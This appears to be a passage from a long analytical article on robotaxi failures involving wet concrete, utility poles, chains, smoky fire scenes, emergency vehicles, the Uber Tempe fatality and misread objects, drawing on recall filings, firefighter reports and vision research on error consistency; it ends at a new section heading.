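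Cruise said only that the car had "entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete", so the roles of the map, the sensors and the planner can only be inferred. The map presumably showed the street as it was before the work began. Lidar measures shape, and fresh concrete is about as flat as a road. The cones should have been easy to detect, so it is more likely that the software did not connect them into a closed line, or that it found a gap and treated it as a way through. The Christian Science Monitor's *A robotaxi, a collision, and the bumpy road to an AI future* describes the car plowing through the cones, which would suggest that the planner gave them too little weight.

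Either way, the incident is weak evidence about physical commonsense. It shows that the car did not recognise a closed road, but nobody outside Cruise can tell whether it would have recognised wet concrete with no cones around it.

### A pole with a low damage score

Waymo's 2024 recall reveals much more about the software. On May 21 of that year, a Waymo going to pick up a passenger in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over. The car was travelling at 8 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-7794* (2024). It was empty, and nobody was hurt.

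In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

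Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm the car would do or suffer by touching the object. A driverless car needs something like this because streets are full of drifting leaves, plastic bags and overhanging twigs, and a car that avoided all of them would keep braking for no reason. The planner's collision term is roughly the chance of contact multiplied by the damage score. If that score is close to zero, a path through the pole gets about the same penalty as a clear one, even when contact is certain.

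The car's sensors detected the pole, but the software gave it the wrong score. The map also contributed because it lacked a hard edge, which would have kept the car away from the pole regardless of the score.

Waymo and Koopman disagree about how much the map was to blame. Waymo told The Robot Report that the problem was "a mapping and software issue". It updated the software to respond better to poles and added hard edges around them to the map. Koopman, writing on the blog Safe Autonomy (2024), counters that the map contained no error, because the whole alley was drivable except for the poles, and that changing the map was a workaround. Koopman seems right. Hard edges only keep a car from hitting poles that somebody has mapped, and they would be unnecessary if the software assigned the right penalty to hitting a pole.

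Koopman also calls the crash a reminder that these vehicles "lack common sense". He speculates that the software labels each type of object as acceptable to hit or not, and that the label was wrong for all utility poles. The filing fits this only loosely, because Waymo lists the low score as one of the conditions for a crash, which suggests that some poles received a higher score. The software may instead have scored each object by its appearance and gotten some of them wrong.

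If Koopman's guess is correct, the crash looks more like a typing error than missing commonsense. The system had a place to record how hard an object is, which was the right piece of knowledge, but the value there was wrong. A person has many reasons to believe that a utility pole is solid, since it holds up heavy cables, has stood through storms and is as thick as a tree trunk. Someone who had somehow come to think that poles are soft would drop the idea on seeing one. The Waymo had no other knowledge of this kind to correct the wrong value, or none that reached the planner in time.

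The fourth condition implies that in many places the cars had been steering clear of poles because of something else nearby, such as a parked car or a fence. To an observer, this would have looked the same as knowing that poles are solid. Koopman finds it shocking that the fault went undetected through reviews, simulation and road tests, but it would not have shown up in a cluttered alley or when the car drove down the middle. This is a problem for anyone who judges a car's competence by its performance, as much when it drives well as when it makes strange errors.

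### Gates and chains

Waymo's cars also had a longer series of collisions with barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected behaviour by the cars in May 2024. It wrote in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024) that several had hit "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". Its first request for information listed seven collisions with gates or chains since December 2022. Waymo later told the agency of nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury.

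The resulting recall covered 1,212 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. Waymo does not say how many of the 16 collisions had each cause, and it reports no other cause and does not mention a damage score.

There are reasons to suspect both the cars' perception and their maps. A chain is thin, so few laser pulses hit it, and most of the space between its posts is empty. A human driver who sees two posts with a dark line sagging between them can recognize a chain without seeing every link, because people hang chains across driveways to keep cars out. A gate can be open when a mapping car passes and shut a month later. Waymo does not assign the map any role in these collisions, but NHTSA asked how the company handles traffic control devices that move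 after it has mapped an area.

As a remedy, Waymo updated the software across its whole fleet by December 26, 2024. It says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025, citing both this recall and the one for the utility pole.

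That same month, a Waymo stopped at a closed barrier arm at the entrance to a Los Angeles car park, then moved forward at 2 mph and hit the arm, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-11467* (2025). The car had evidently detected the arm, at least at first, since it stopped for it. One collision is little evidence of whether the update worked overall, but it shows that a car can stop for a barrier without treating it as something that stays in the way until it opens.

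### Depth, firmness, weight and give

A driver with physical commonsense would make four kinds of judgment in these scenes, most of them based on how things look and where they are.

*Depth* is hard to measure directly because muddy water hides the road from both cameras and people. Drivers estimate it from the surroundings, such as how far the water reaches up a parked car's wheels, whether the road dips under a bridge, and how well other cars get through. A robotaxi whose map records the road's height could in principle do better by subtracting that from the height of the water's surface. But the result would be wrong if the road had washed away. The Miami Herald (2026) points out that shallow-looking water can hide washed-out pavement and fast currents.

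A car floats once it displaces its own weight in water. A 2,200-kilogram car with a flat, watertight floor of eight square metres must displace 2.2 cubic metres, which happens when the water surface is about 28 centimetres above the floor. If the floor is 18 centimetres off the ground, the car floats in water about 46 centimetres deep, well below the door handles. Few drivers could do this calculation, and many would guess too high, so everyday knowledge is not a perfect guide here either.

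*Firmness* is whether a surface will support the car. Wet and dry concrete have nearly the same shape, and people tell them apart partly by the sheen and partly by the wooden forms, tools and workers around the edge.

An object has *give* if it yields when something hits it. The plastic posts beside a bicycle lane and the steel bollards outside a bank are both thin and upright, so a system that assessed objects by shape alone would confuse them. A driver expects the bollards to be solid because they are there to stop cars.

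Waymo could supply each of these to its planner as a separate number, and it seems to have done so for how much an object gives when hit. Commonsense would connect them, so that learning about one hazard would help with the next. The repairs so far have not done this, since weather limits don't help a car avoid wet concrete and a hard edge around a pole doesn't help it avoid a chain.

In some floods, a driver who cannot tell how deep the water is can simply turn around, because a detour takes a few minutes and a wrong guess may ruin the car. Waymo could build that preference into a planner by raising the penalty for entering water of uncertain depth, without improving its ability to judge depth, but more cars would then stop at puddles.

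## Robotaxis at fires and other emergency scenes

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and that firefighters had not yet coned off. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote worker guided it out in reverse, and the firefighters then put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), and Quartz (2026) places the event in Las Vegas.

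Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles, every purpose-built robotaxi it had on public roads. The recall did not cover its separate fleet of retrofitted test cars, according to The Star's *Zoox recalls robotaxis after incident at smoky scene of fire* (2026). Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", particularly at emergency scenes. It left the field for the cause blank, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. The hard braking suggests that the car detected something once it was inside, but Zoox does not say whether that was the smoke, a fire engine or a person.

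### Detecting smoke and inferring a fire

Smoke particles scatter and absorb light, which dims a camera's view of anything behind them. Smoke affects lidar more because each pulse crosses it twice. If smoke halved the light every five metres (an invented figure), a camera would receive 1/16 of the usual light from an object 20 metres into the smoke, and a lidar sensor would receive 1/256 of its usual return.

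The smoke also reflects part of each pulse, so the lidar records a scatter of faint points where there is nothing solid. Rain, exhaust fumes and steam from manholes do the same. Engineers commonly filter out such points to avoid needless braking, but the filter can also remove a fire's smoke. Radar passes through smoke easily, but its picture is coarse, and it would probably miss a hose lying on the road.

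A person can't see through smoke either. But even without seeing a flame or a fire engine, a driver who sees smoke pouring across a street infers that something is burning, that fire crews are there or on their way, and that some of them may be on foot in the part of the road the smoke hides.

Even without that knowledge, the driver could follow the old rule of going slowly enough to stop within the distance you can see. A car that can see ten metres ahead, reacts in a quarter of a second and brakes at seven metres per second squared can stop in time only if it is going about 23 mph or less. As with the cones around the wet cement, a general reason for caution would have been enough. People break this rule too, which is why smoke and fog cause pile-ups on fast roads. Zoox has not published the car's speed or the thickness of the smoke, so it is hard to say whether an attentive driver would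 almost never have made the same mistake.

According to the first version of its report, submitted to NHTSA on July 8, Zoox had only strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires. On July 15 it released new software that it says "enhances existing capability" to detect heavy smoke. The car therefore already had some ability to detect smoke, but that ability fell short in Las Vegas. Better smoke detection would probably have kept the car out of that scene, but it would not help at a fire where the wind was blowing the smoke away from the car.

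### What San Francisco's firefighters wrote down

The most detailed record of robotaxis at emergencies comes from the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* forms, which officers filled in between April 2022 and August 2023. The department had 55 of these reports by August 8, 2023, most written since May, according to Mission Local (2023). In June the department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident".

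The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides for a state hearing, gives a much larger figure of almost 600 incidents of all kinds since driverless operations began. The city thought this was a fraction of the true number, because Cruise and Waymo did not disclose how often their cars stopped unexpectedly. Neither figure is a failure rate. Firefighters do not write up every encounter, and sometimes filed the same one twice.

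The reports cover three different failures. A car may not detect the scene at all. It may detect the objects there without registering what they mean, as when it treats a fire hose as a bump in the road. Or it may detect the emergency and stop where stopping does harm, although stopping is usually safe. The firefighters could see only what the cars did, so the table's last column is an inference.

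| Incident | What the car did | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022, 17th Street (Cruise) | Stopped beside a garbage truck, closing the street to a fire engine | Harmful stop |
| June 2022, Anza Street (Cruise) | Stopped at fire hoses, then drove over them at 10–15 mph | Missed the meaning |
| March 2023, Clay Street (two Cruise cars) | Drove through caution tape and into a fallen wire | Unclear |
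| April 2023, fire drill (Cruise) | Stopped at cones, then drove in and through a jet of water | Missed the meaning |
| May 2023, Powell Street (Cruise) | Ran over several lengths of hose | Unclear |
| June 2023, Julian Avenue (Waymo) | Stopped in a narrow street, delaying a rescue crew by about four minutes | Harmful stop |
| July 2023, Post Street (Cruise) | Stopped where a ladder truck needed to stand | Harmful stop |

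On Anza Street, the hoses were carrying water to an active fire. The car may have classified them as low objects it could safely cross. That is roughly true for the car, but firefighters at the other end depend on the water. A damage score like the one Waymo used for utility poles would not account for the firefighters if it covered only harm to the car and the object it touched. Alternatively, the car may have stopped for some other reason and never detected the hoses. California law forbids driving over a fire hose, so engineers could have written that rule into the software.

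One report includes a direct comparison with human drivers. On August 21, 2023, a fire crew was putting out a burning car on Silver Avenue. According to an officer, all the approaching motorists stopped and made U-turns. A Cruise car came up fast, ran over the hose and stopped just short of the fire engine. It later moved around the corner and blocked a side street, staying for about 45 minutes in all. This is only one officer's recollection, but it comes close to testing whether a human would have made the same error, since the other drivers were on the same road at the same time.

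### The wire on Clay Street

On March 21, 2023, a windstorm brought down trees and overhead trolleybus wires in San Francisco. Firefighters closed a block of Clay Street with caution tape and sandwich boards. Two empty Cruise cars drove through the tape and caught a low-hanging wire on their rooftop equipment. The transit agency had already cut the power. The cars continued uphill through a second line of tape until the tension in the wire stopped them.

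Tape and wire are thin, like the chains that Waymo's cars hit, so the cars may have failed to detect them. The boards should have been easier to detect. The officer who wrote the report was also troubled that the car did not recognise that it had hit a heavy wire or that it was dragging the wire for half a block.

Six months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian under its body. In both cases, the car kept driving while something it had caught resisted its motion. People at Cruise knew about the wire, because two employees had gone to Clay Street and freed the cars by backing them down the hill. It is unknown whether anyone at the company drew a general lesson from it.

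### When stopping does the harm

In the April 2022 case, Engine 12 was heading to a fire when it came up behind a garbage truck whose driver was out collecting trash. The engine would normally have gone around, but a Cruise car coming the other way stopped exactly alongside the truck. The car did not make way despite the siren, so the engine was stuck until the garbage collector came running and moved the truck.

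In several reported incidents, flashing lights seem to have kept the cars from moving. In August 2023, a Cruise car stood in front of a fire station and drove off only after the crew inside had turned off all the truck's lights. On a freeway, another crew switched off its lights to get a stopped Waymo moving again. At a crash that had injured a police officer, police moved the car that was shielding the scene, and the crews turned off their warning lights so that a Cruise car could "reset". On Parnassus Avenue, however, a Cruise car did not move even after the lights went off, and the fire truck had to drive over construction cones to get past.

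A simple rule to stop for emergency lights and stay stopped while they flash would produce this behaviour. The rule is sensible for a car at the curb, but in front of a fire station it creates a deadlock, because the engine can't leave until the car moves and the car won't move until the lights go off. The car detects the engine, but the rule omits the reason for yielding, which is to let the engine through. A driver who knows the reason will try something else if stopping blocks the engine.

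The textbook planner has a similar gap. Its cost formula counts the robotaxi's own delay but not the delay it imposes on others, so waiting adds little to the total. Engineers could add a term for other people's delay, but the right value depends on who is waiting and what they are trying to do.

At the Post Street fire, flames were coming out of a top-floor window of a fully occupied apartment building at about four in the morning. A Cruise car had stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on, blocking both places where the ladder truck could have raised its ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds before giving up and moving to the far side of the street. The car then drove away. Few human drivers would stay stopped between a fire truck and a burning building, even though many would not know where a ladder truck has to stand.

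The problem has outlasted Cruise. In ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026), Mariano Elias of the fire department described engines ending up nose to nose with a Waymo that "realizes our sirens are on but stops". He said the department had 31 internal documents on such incidents but did not give the period they covered.

An incident at a freeway grass fire in August 2025 does not clearly fit any of the three failures. The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written digest that cites TechCrunch, reports that highway police were directing traffic to reverse on Interstate 280, but a Waymo could not. A remote worker called 911, and an officer spent about 30 minutes moving the car. If the car's software did not let it reverse along a freeway, it would have been stuck even if it had understood the officers' instructions.

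### Whether the delays harmed patients

The most serious allegation is that two Cruise cars delayed an ambulance carrying a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit in San Francisco on August 14, 2023. The Cruise cars had stopped in the right-hand lanes of a four-lane, one-way street, while a fire engine and a police car stood in the other lanes to protect the patient. According to the ambulance crew, the ambulance could not leave until an officer moved the police car. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching the hospital. The crew wrote that the delay, "no matter how minimal", had contributed to a poor outcome.

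Cruise denied that its cars had trapped the ambulance. A spokesperson told SFGate reporter Bindman that one car had cleared the scene, that traffic to the right of the other car was unblocked, and that the ambulance had a clear path. This contradicts the crew's account that the cars occupied both right-hand lanes. The incident database that reprints The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023) now states at the top of the case that later reports cleared Cruise of fault.

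According to a note on the crew's first report, the department was still trying to find out how long the cars had stopped and how long the ambulance had waited. Without those times, nobody could estimate how the delay affected a patient with such severe injuries. The crew had good reason to be angry, but the evidence does not establish that the robotaxis contributed to the death.

In 2026 a Waymo picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, blocked an ambulance, according to Axios' *Feds to Waymo no more excuses* (2026). The delay lasted about two minutes, according to *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies*, from the news digest AI Directory. The Machine Herald reports that local emergency officials said the delay did not affect any patient's outcome and that responders had reached the scene within about 57 seconds.

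In many of the San Francisco cases, too, the emergency turned out to be minor or a false alarm. At an apartment building on Pine Street in April 2023, a remote Cruise worker apologised to a fire officer for the "inconvenience". The officer replied that it could have been a matter of life and death if someone had needed rescuing by ladder. Judging these stops only by whether a patient died would give the cars credit for luck. Crash statistics count these stops only if there is also a collision.

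### Common emergencies and the long tail

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, wrote that vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. Morrison named no companies or incidents, as Shepardson of Reuters points out, but Axios reports that Waymo was plainly the target. In late May, local media reported that a Waymo in Dallas had partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building.

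Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", which in safety engineering means that a system works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. Morrison added that emergency scenes are "not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

The number of calls supports this. San Francisco's busiest fire engine answers about 9,100 a year, or 25 a day. A Waymo spokesperson said the company's cars encounter active emergency vehicles 50,000 times a week in California alone, according to *Waymo Handles 50,000 Emergency Vehicle Encounters a Week*, an article on the AI-written site Live in the Future. If that figure is right and the cars handled 99.9% of these encounters well, they would still mishandle 50 a week.

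The long tail of rare situations, the standard explanation for strange errors, is a weak explanation for errors involving a siren or a blocked fire station, because Waymo must have an enormous number of recordings of these to learn from. Either the developers gave these situations too little priority, as Morrison's call for them to "focus their resources" implies, or more examples are not enough to teach a car what an emergency crew needs. The low rate of reported failures fits the first explanation somewhat better, but the stops in front of engines, which firefighters were still describing three years later, give some support to the second.

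Morrison's point needs qualifying because, although emergencies are common as a category, each scene has its own arrangement of hoses, vehicles and people. A fire behind smoke with no cones is rare, and Zoox found no other case in its records. People cope with this variety partly because one idea, that the crew needs room to work, applies to nearly every scene.

### What companies and regulators have changed

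Much of Waymo's public effort has gone into training emergency responders. The company says it has trained more than 35,000 of them, according to AI Directory, and in December 2025 it launched an online course with the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA, 2025). Waymo (2024) reports that an outside assessment found its first responder program consistent with industry standards. Training helps firefighters move a stalled car but doesn't prevent the stall. San Francisco complained in 2023 that the robotaxi companies' training did not address the problems its crews were having. Its fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles." The city asked the companies to change the cars, including by improving their perception of tape, cones and wires, and to set up exclusion zones around emergencies more quickly.

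Waymo declined to comment to Axios on Morrison's letter. NHTSA promised to meet developers by the end of July 2026, but no public account of the meetings had turned up by early December. The agency has also opened a public docket for new federal guidance that covers emergency responders, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A software recall in November 2026 dealt with a related problem, how robotaxis respond to officers directing traffic.

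Texas now requires licences and emergency response plans for robotaxi fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*. Moon (2026) reports in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* that California will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes. Most of the delays that San Francisco's firefighters timed in 2023 would fall below that threshold because they lasted ten minutes or less, and the ladder crew on Post Street could wait only 30 seconds.

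## Cars that misread what their sensors show

Firefighters could describe what a robotaxi did at a fire, but not which step of its software failed. Crash investigators or the companies themselves have identified the step that failed in a few other collisions.

Perception has three steps that can fail separately. *Detection* registers that something is there, *classification* labels it, and *tracking* links detections over time into a single object with a history. The software uses both the label and the history to predict motion, so a classification error may first show up as a bad prediction.

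Waymo's cars probably failed to detect the barrier in some of their 16 collisions with chains or gates. Waymo told NHTSA that it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before the agency began its investigation. Waymo's software update may have enabled the cars to predict a chain between two driveway posts, or it may only have made them better at detecting thin objects.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

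At about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo SUV, was running Uber's experimental driving software. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise, so the car was not driverless, but the operator was streaming a television show on a phone.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software had interpreted its sensor data on the pedestrian. The car was travelling at about 44 mph for most of this time.

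| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
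| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The wrong label alone might not have been fatal. The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history and the typical goal for its class, but it discarded that history whenever the label changed. It then treated her as a new object with no known speed and usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

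When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history, the goal it assigned to the object made its forecast wrong. The software expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. Even the correct label might not have produced a correct forecast, because the software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only by using their speed, and only after it had continuously classified them as pedestrians.

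A much simpler forecast, a straight line through her earlier positions, would have predicted the collision without identifying her. Going by the lane widths, she walked roughly 30 feet between the first detection and the impact, or 5.4 feet per second. At that pace she would have reached the edge of the car's lane about 1.3 seconds before impact, which is close to what the software recorded, so she was walking at a fairly steady speed.

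The lost seconds mattered because Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. The car therefore needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.8 mph, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before reaching the pedestrian. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the software was still predicting that a bicycle would stay in the next lane. When it predicted a collision, at 1.2 seconds, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because it was worried about false alarms.

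The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact. People take for granted that an object doesn't stop moving when they change their minds about what it is. Someone who sees a shape crossing a dark road and takes it first for a dog and then for a child still uses the movement they have already seen to judge where it is going.

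Still, a car can do without this knowledge if it has a good enough safety system. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. But if the simulation is even roughly right, an ordinary driver-assistance feature would probably have saved her life.

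Uber made both general and specific repairs. The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, which supplies the missing knowledge for every kind of object. A narrower repair was to include crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals. Uber could have foreseen the need for this, because its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the median had brick paths that looked like a walkway, although signs told people not to cross there. Uber also removed action suppression. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time.

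### A bus that bends in the middle

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) describes three conditions that led to the error. The software first perceived both sections of the articulated bus as it pulled out from a stop. The bus then moved into the car's lane, where its rear section completely hid the front one. Within a few seconds, the bus slowed down close to the car. The software calculated that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would move with it, so the car braked too late.

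The software evidently represented the bus as two connected parts, the second following the first, so the error was not simple ignorance of how such buses work. The software gave more weight to its assumption about the front, which it could not observe, than to the rear, which was slowing down right ahead of it. The joint keeps the two sections at a nearly fixed distance, so a driver who knows that the bus bends in the middle also knows that, on a straight road, the front can't keep going while the rear slows.

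Six months later another Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after its software had lost track of her. In the bus case, the software kept a record of a hidden object but did not correct it when new evidence arrived. This is further evidence that such cars have some memory of what they can no longer detect, but they also need a way to revise that memory.

Cruise updated its software two days after the collision and recalled the earlier versions on 300 vehicles. It says the error would not recur but does not say what it changed. The Drive's *Cruise recalls all of its autonomous cars after bus crash* reports that the update helped the cars recognise articulated vehicles. That explanation is odd if the software had already perceived both sections of the bus. Cruise may have taught the software that the two sections move at the same speed, or it may have just added a special rule, though a sound one,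 to rely on whichever section is in view.

Cruise called the collision an "anomalous occurrence". The combination of conditions may well have been rare, but a software release had introduced the fault only ten weeks earlier. An update can therefore remove an ability the car already had.

### A pickup on a tow truck

On December 11, 2023, a driverless Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

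The tow truck was driving straight along the shared center turn lane, which is not for through traffic. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), it was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the lane to the right, where the Waymo was approaching from behind. The pickup's rearmost wheels, which must have been its front wheels because it was facing backwards, were turned to one side. That would explain why the pickup kept trailing at an angle.

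Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes both collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move, which it blames on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. It does not give the predicted path, but the pickup's position suggests that the software expected a lane change to the left. A vehicle that moves forward with its leading end in the left lane and its tail in the right lane is normally making one. Suppose that the pickup was moving at 25 mph and pointing 20 degrees to the left of the road's direction. If it had been driving in the direction it pointed, it would have moved sideways at 25 × sin 20°, or about 8.6 mph, and crossed a whole lane in about a second, so a planner that expected this would have had no reason to brake.

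A person driving behind the pickup would use the knowledge that a towed truck goes where the tow truck goes. Software could have used a simpler check that doesn't require representing towing, which is to compare its last few forecasts with what then happened. It would have found that the pickup had seemed about to leave the lane for several seconds without leaving it, and it could have stopped relying on those forecasts.

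Waymo began installing an update nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12, 2024. The recall covered 444 vehicles. Waymo's report describes the remedy only as a new software release, so it is unclear whether the cars now link a towed vehicle to the one pulling it or have a special rule for vehicles at odd angles. A special rule would fail on a trailer that swings in some other way.

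### Officers and roadblocks in 2026

Waymo's most recent case also involves something that passed out of view. In November 2026 it recalled its software after a car following a police officer's directions at an intersection had a collision. Something had temporarily blocked the car's view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and concerned cars that did not stay stopped for hand signals.

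The software most likely dropped the instruction to stop when the officer disappeared from view, although Waymo has not published enough to confirm this. That would be the opposite of Cruise's error with the bus, where the software relied for too long on its estimate of a hidden object. The missing social knowledge is that an officer's order still applies when a van drives between you and the officer. Waymo completed an update on November 6 that it says improves the response to such commands. Keeping the last signal in force for a fixed number of seconds would cover many cases, but a car with that rule might set off too early if the van broke down, or wait unnecessarily after the officer had left.

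In another recent incident, a Waymo on a California freeway tried to pass police who were running a rolling roadblock, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by their first rolling roadblock after moving to California. Hogan still slowed down and stayed behind, reasoning that an officer swerving about with lights on "probably isn't looking for a race".

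Hogan relied on commonsense and needed no rule about rolling roadblocks. The Waymo probably detected the patrol cars, since it tried to get around them, but it treated them as slow traffic. One driver's recollection shows that a person can correctly hold back the first time, though not that every driver would.

Public records often don't show whether a car's perception or its planning failed. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes of cars run by Avride, which was testing in Dallas and Austin with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. Some of the cars hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Such a car may have missed the object, misjudged its edge or planned too tight a path. Avride's August recall of 223 vehicles doesn't settle the question,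 because it described only how the cars might behave, such as changing lanes, merging or veering without yielding or keeping a safe distance. Waymo was similarly vague in its report to NHTSA on freeway construction zones, which cited wrong priorities "and/or" "failing to recognize the construction zone".

### The moon and a truckload of traffic lights

Two of the best-known misreadings come from driver-assistance software, which a human driver must supervise. In videos that Tesla owners shared in 2021, one car mistook a low, yellow moon for an amber traffic light and, according to its driver, kept trying to slow down. Another followed a truck carrying unlit traffic lights, and the car's screen showed a stream of signals floating over the highway.

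In both cases the software made a reasonable match by appearance. A yellow disc against a dark sky looks like an amber light, and the lights on the truck were real traffic lights, though they weren't controlling a junction. People know that a signal stands at a fixed place and controls traffic there, so they can infer that one moving down the highway at the speed of the traffic is being carried as cargo.

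The software could have used geometry alone to distinguish the moon from a traffic light. A light five metres above the camera appears about 3 degrees above the horizontal from 100 metres away and about 6 degrees from 50 metres, while the moon's angle barely changes over that distance. A detailed map would be a more direct fix, because software that expects signals only at mapped junctions can ignore both the moon and the truck. But it would need another way to recognise temporary lights that a road crew puts up overnight.

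### Whether people and machines misread the same images

These cases are a haphazard sample, known because somebody crashed, complained or had a camera running. Vision researchers compare mistakes more systematically, at least for still pictures, by showing the same images to people and machines and checking whether both get the same ones wrong.

Two systems that are both very accurate will agree on most images whatever their methods, so the measure has to allow for chance. Geirhos and Meding (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced *error consistency* for this purpose:

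error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a program each get 900 of 1,000 images right. They agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 82% of the images (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and share about 10 mistakes. If they share 55 mistakes instead, they agree on 91%, and error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they make mistakes on exactly the same images.

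Geirhos and Meding tested convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for recognising images. The networks' errors were only slightly more consistent with people's than chance would produce, but they were remarkably consistent with one another, even across different designs. Cars in a fleet may therefore make the same errors. The two Waymos in Phoenix ran the same software, so unsurprisingly both misjudged the pickup. But the result suggests that even a second network of a different design may not catch the first one's mistakes.

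*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculates confidence intervals for error consistency scores and concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real. But the scores are too noisy to rank models against each other, so claims that a new model makes more human-like errors need larger experiments than researchers have usually run.

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared people and models on pictures with 65 combinations of distortion type (such as blur, noise or low contrast) and level. They grouped these combinations by how much each lowered human accuracy, and excluded those that left people guessing. Vision-language models made the most human-like errors overall, which Xu and colleagues suggest may be because they learn from language. But no model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agree with one another.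 Vision transformers were often more accurate on clear images than convolutional networks, an older design, but their errors were less human-like when the distortion was moderate.

These results may not apply directly to robotaxis. The models that Xu and colleagues tested, such as CLIP and BLIP, were several years old by 2026. A test on single pictures also can't expose the faults in Tempe or behind the San Francisco bus, which arose in how the software carried information from one moment to the next. Even if the Tempe car had recognized objects exactly as people do, it could still have discarded the pedestrian's tracking history.

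Newer models have closed part of the gap with people. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares how people and a decade of models describe scenes. In the latest group, models that combine language with images, the only type of error that remains significant is that a model sometimes relies on different parts of the picture than people do. This type also lowers similarity to human descriptions the least. Average similarity is 0.71 with no error, 0.56 with this type, and 0.47 when the model misunderstands the scene.

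On the road, this type of error could go unnoticed for a long time. A car might stop for a crossing guard only because it detects the painted crosswalk, and drive on when a guard is standing where there is no crosswalk.

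## Traffic cones on the hood and endless loops

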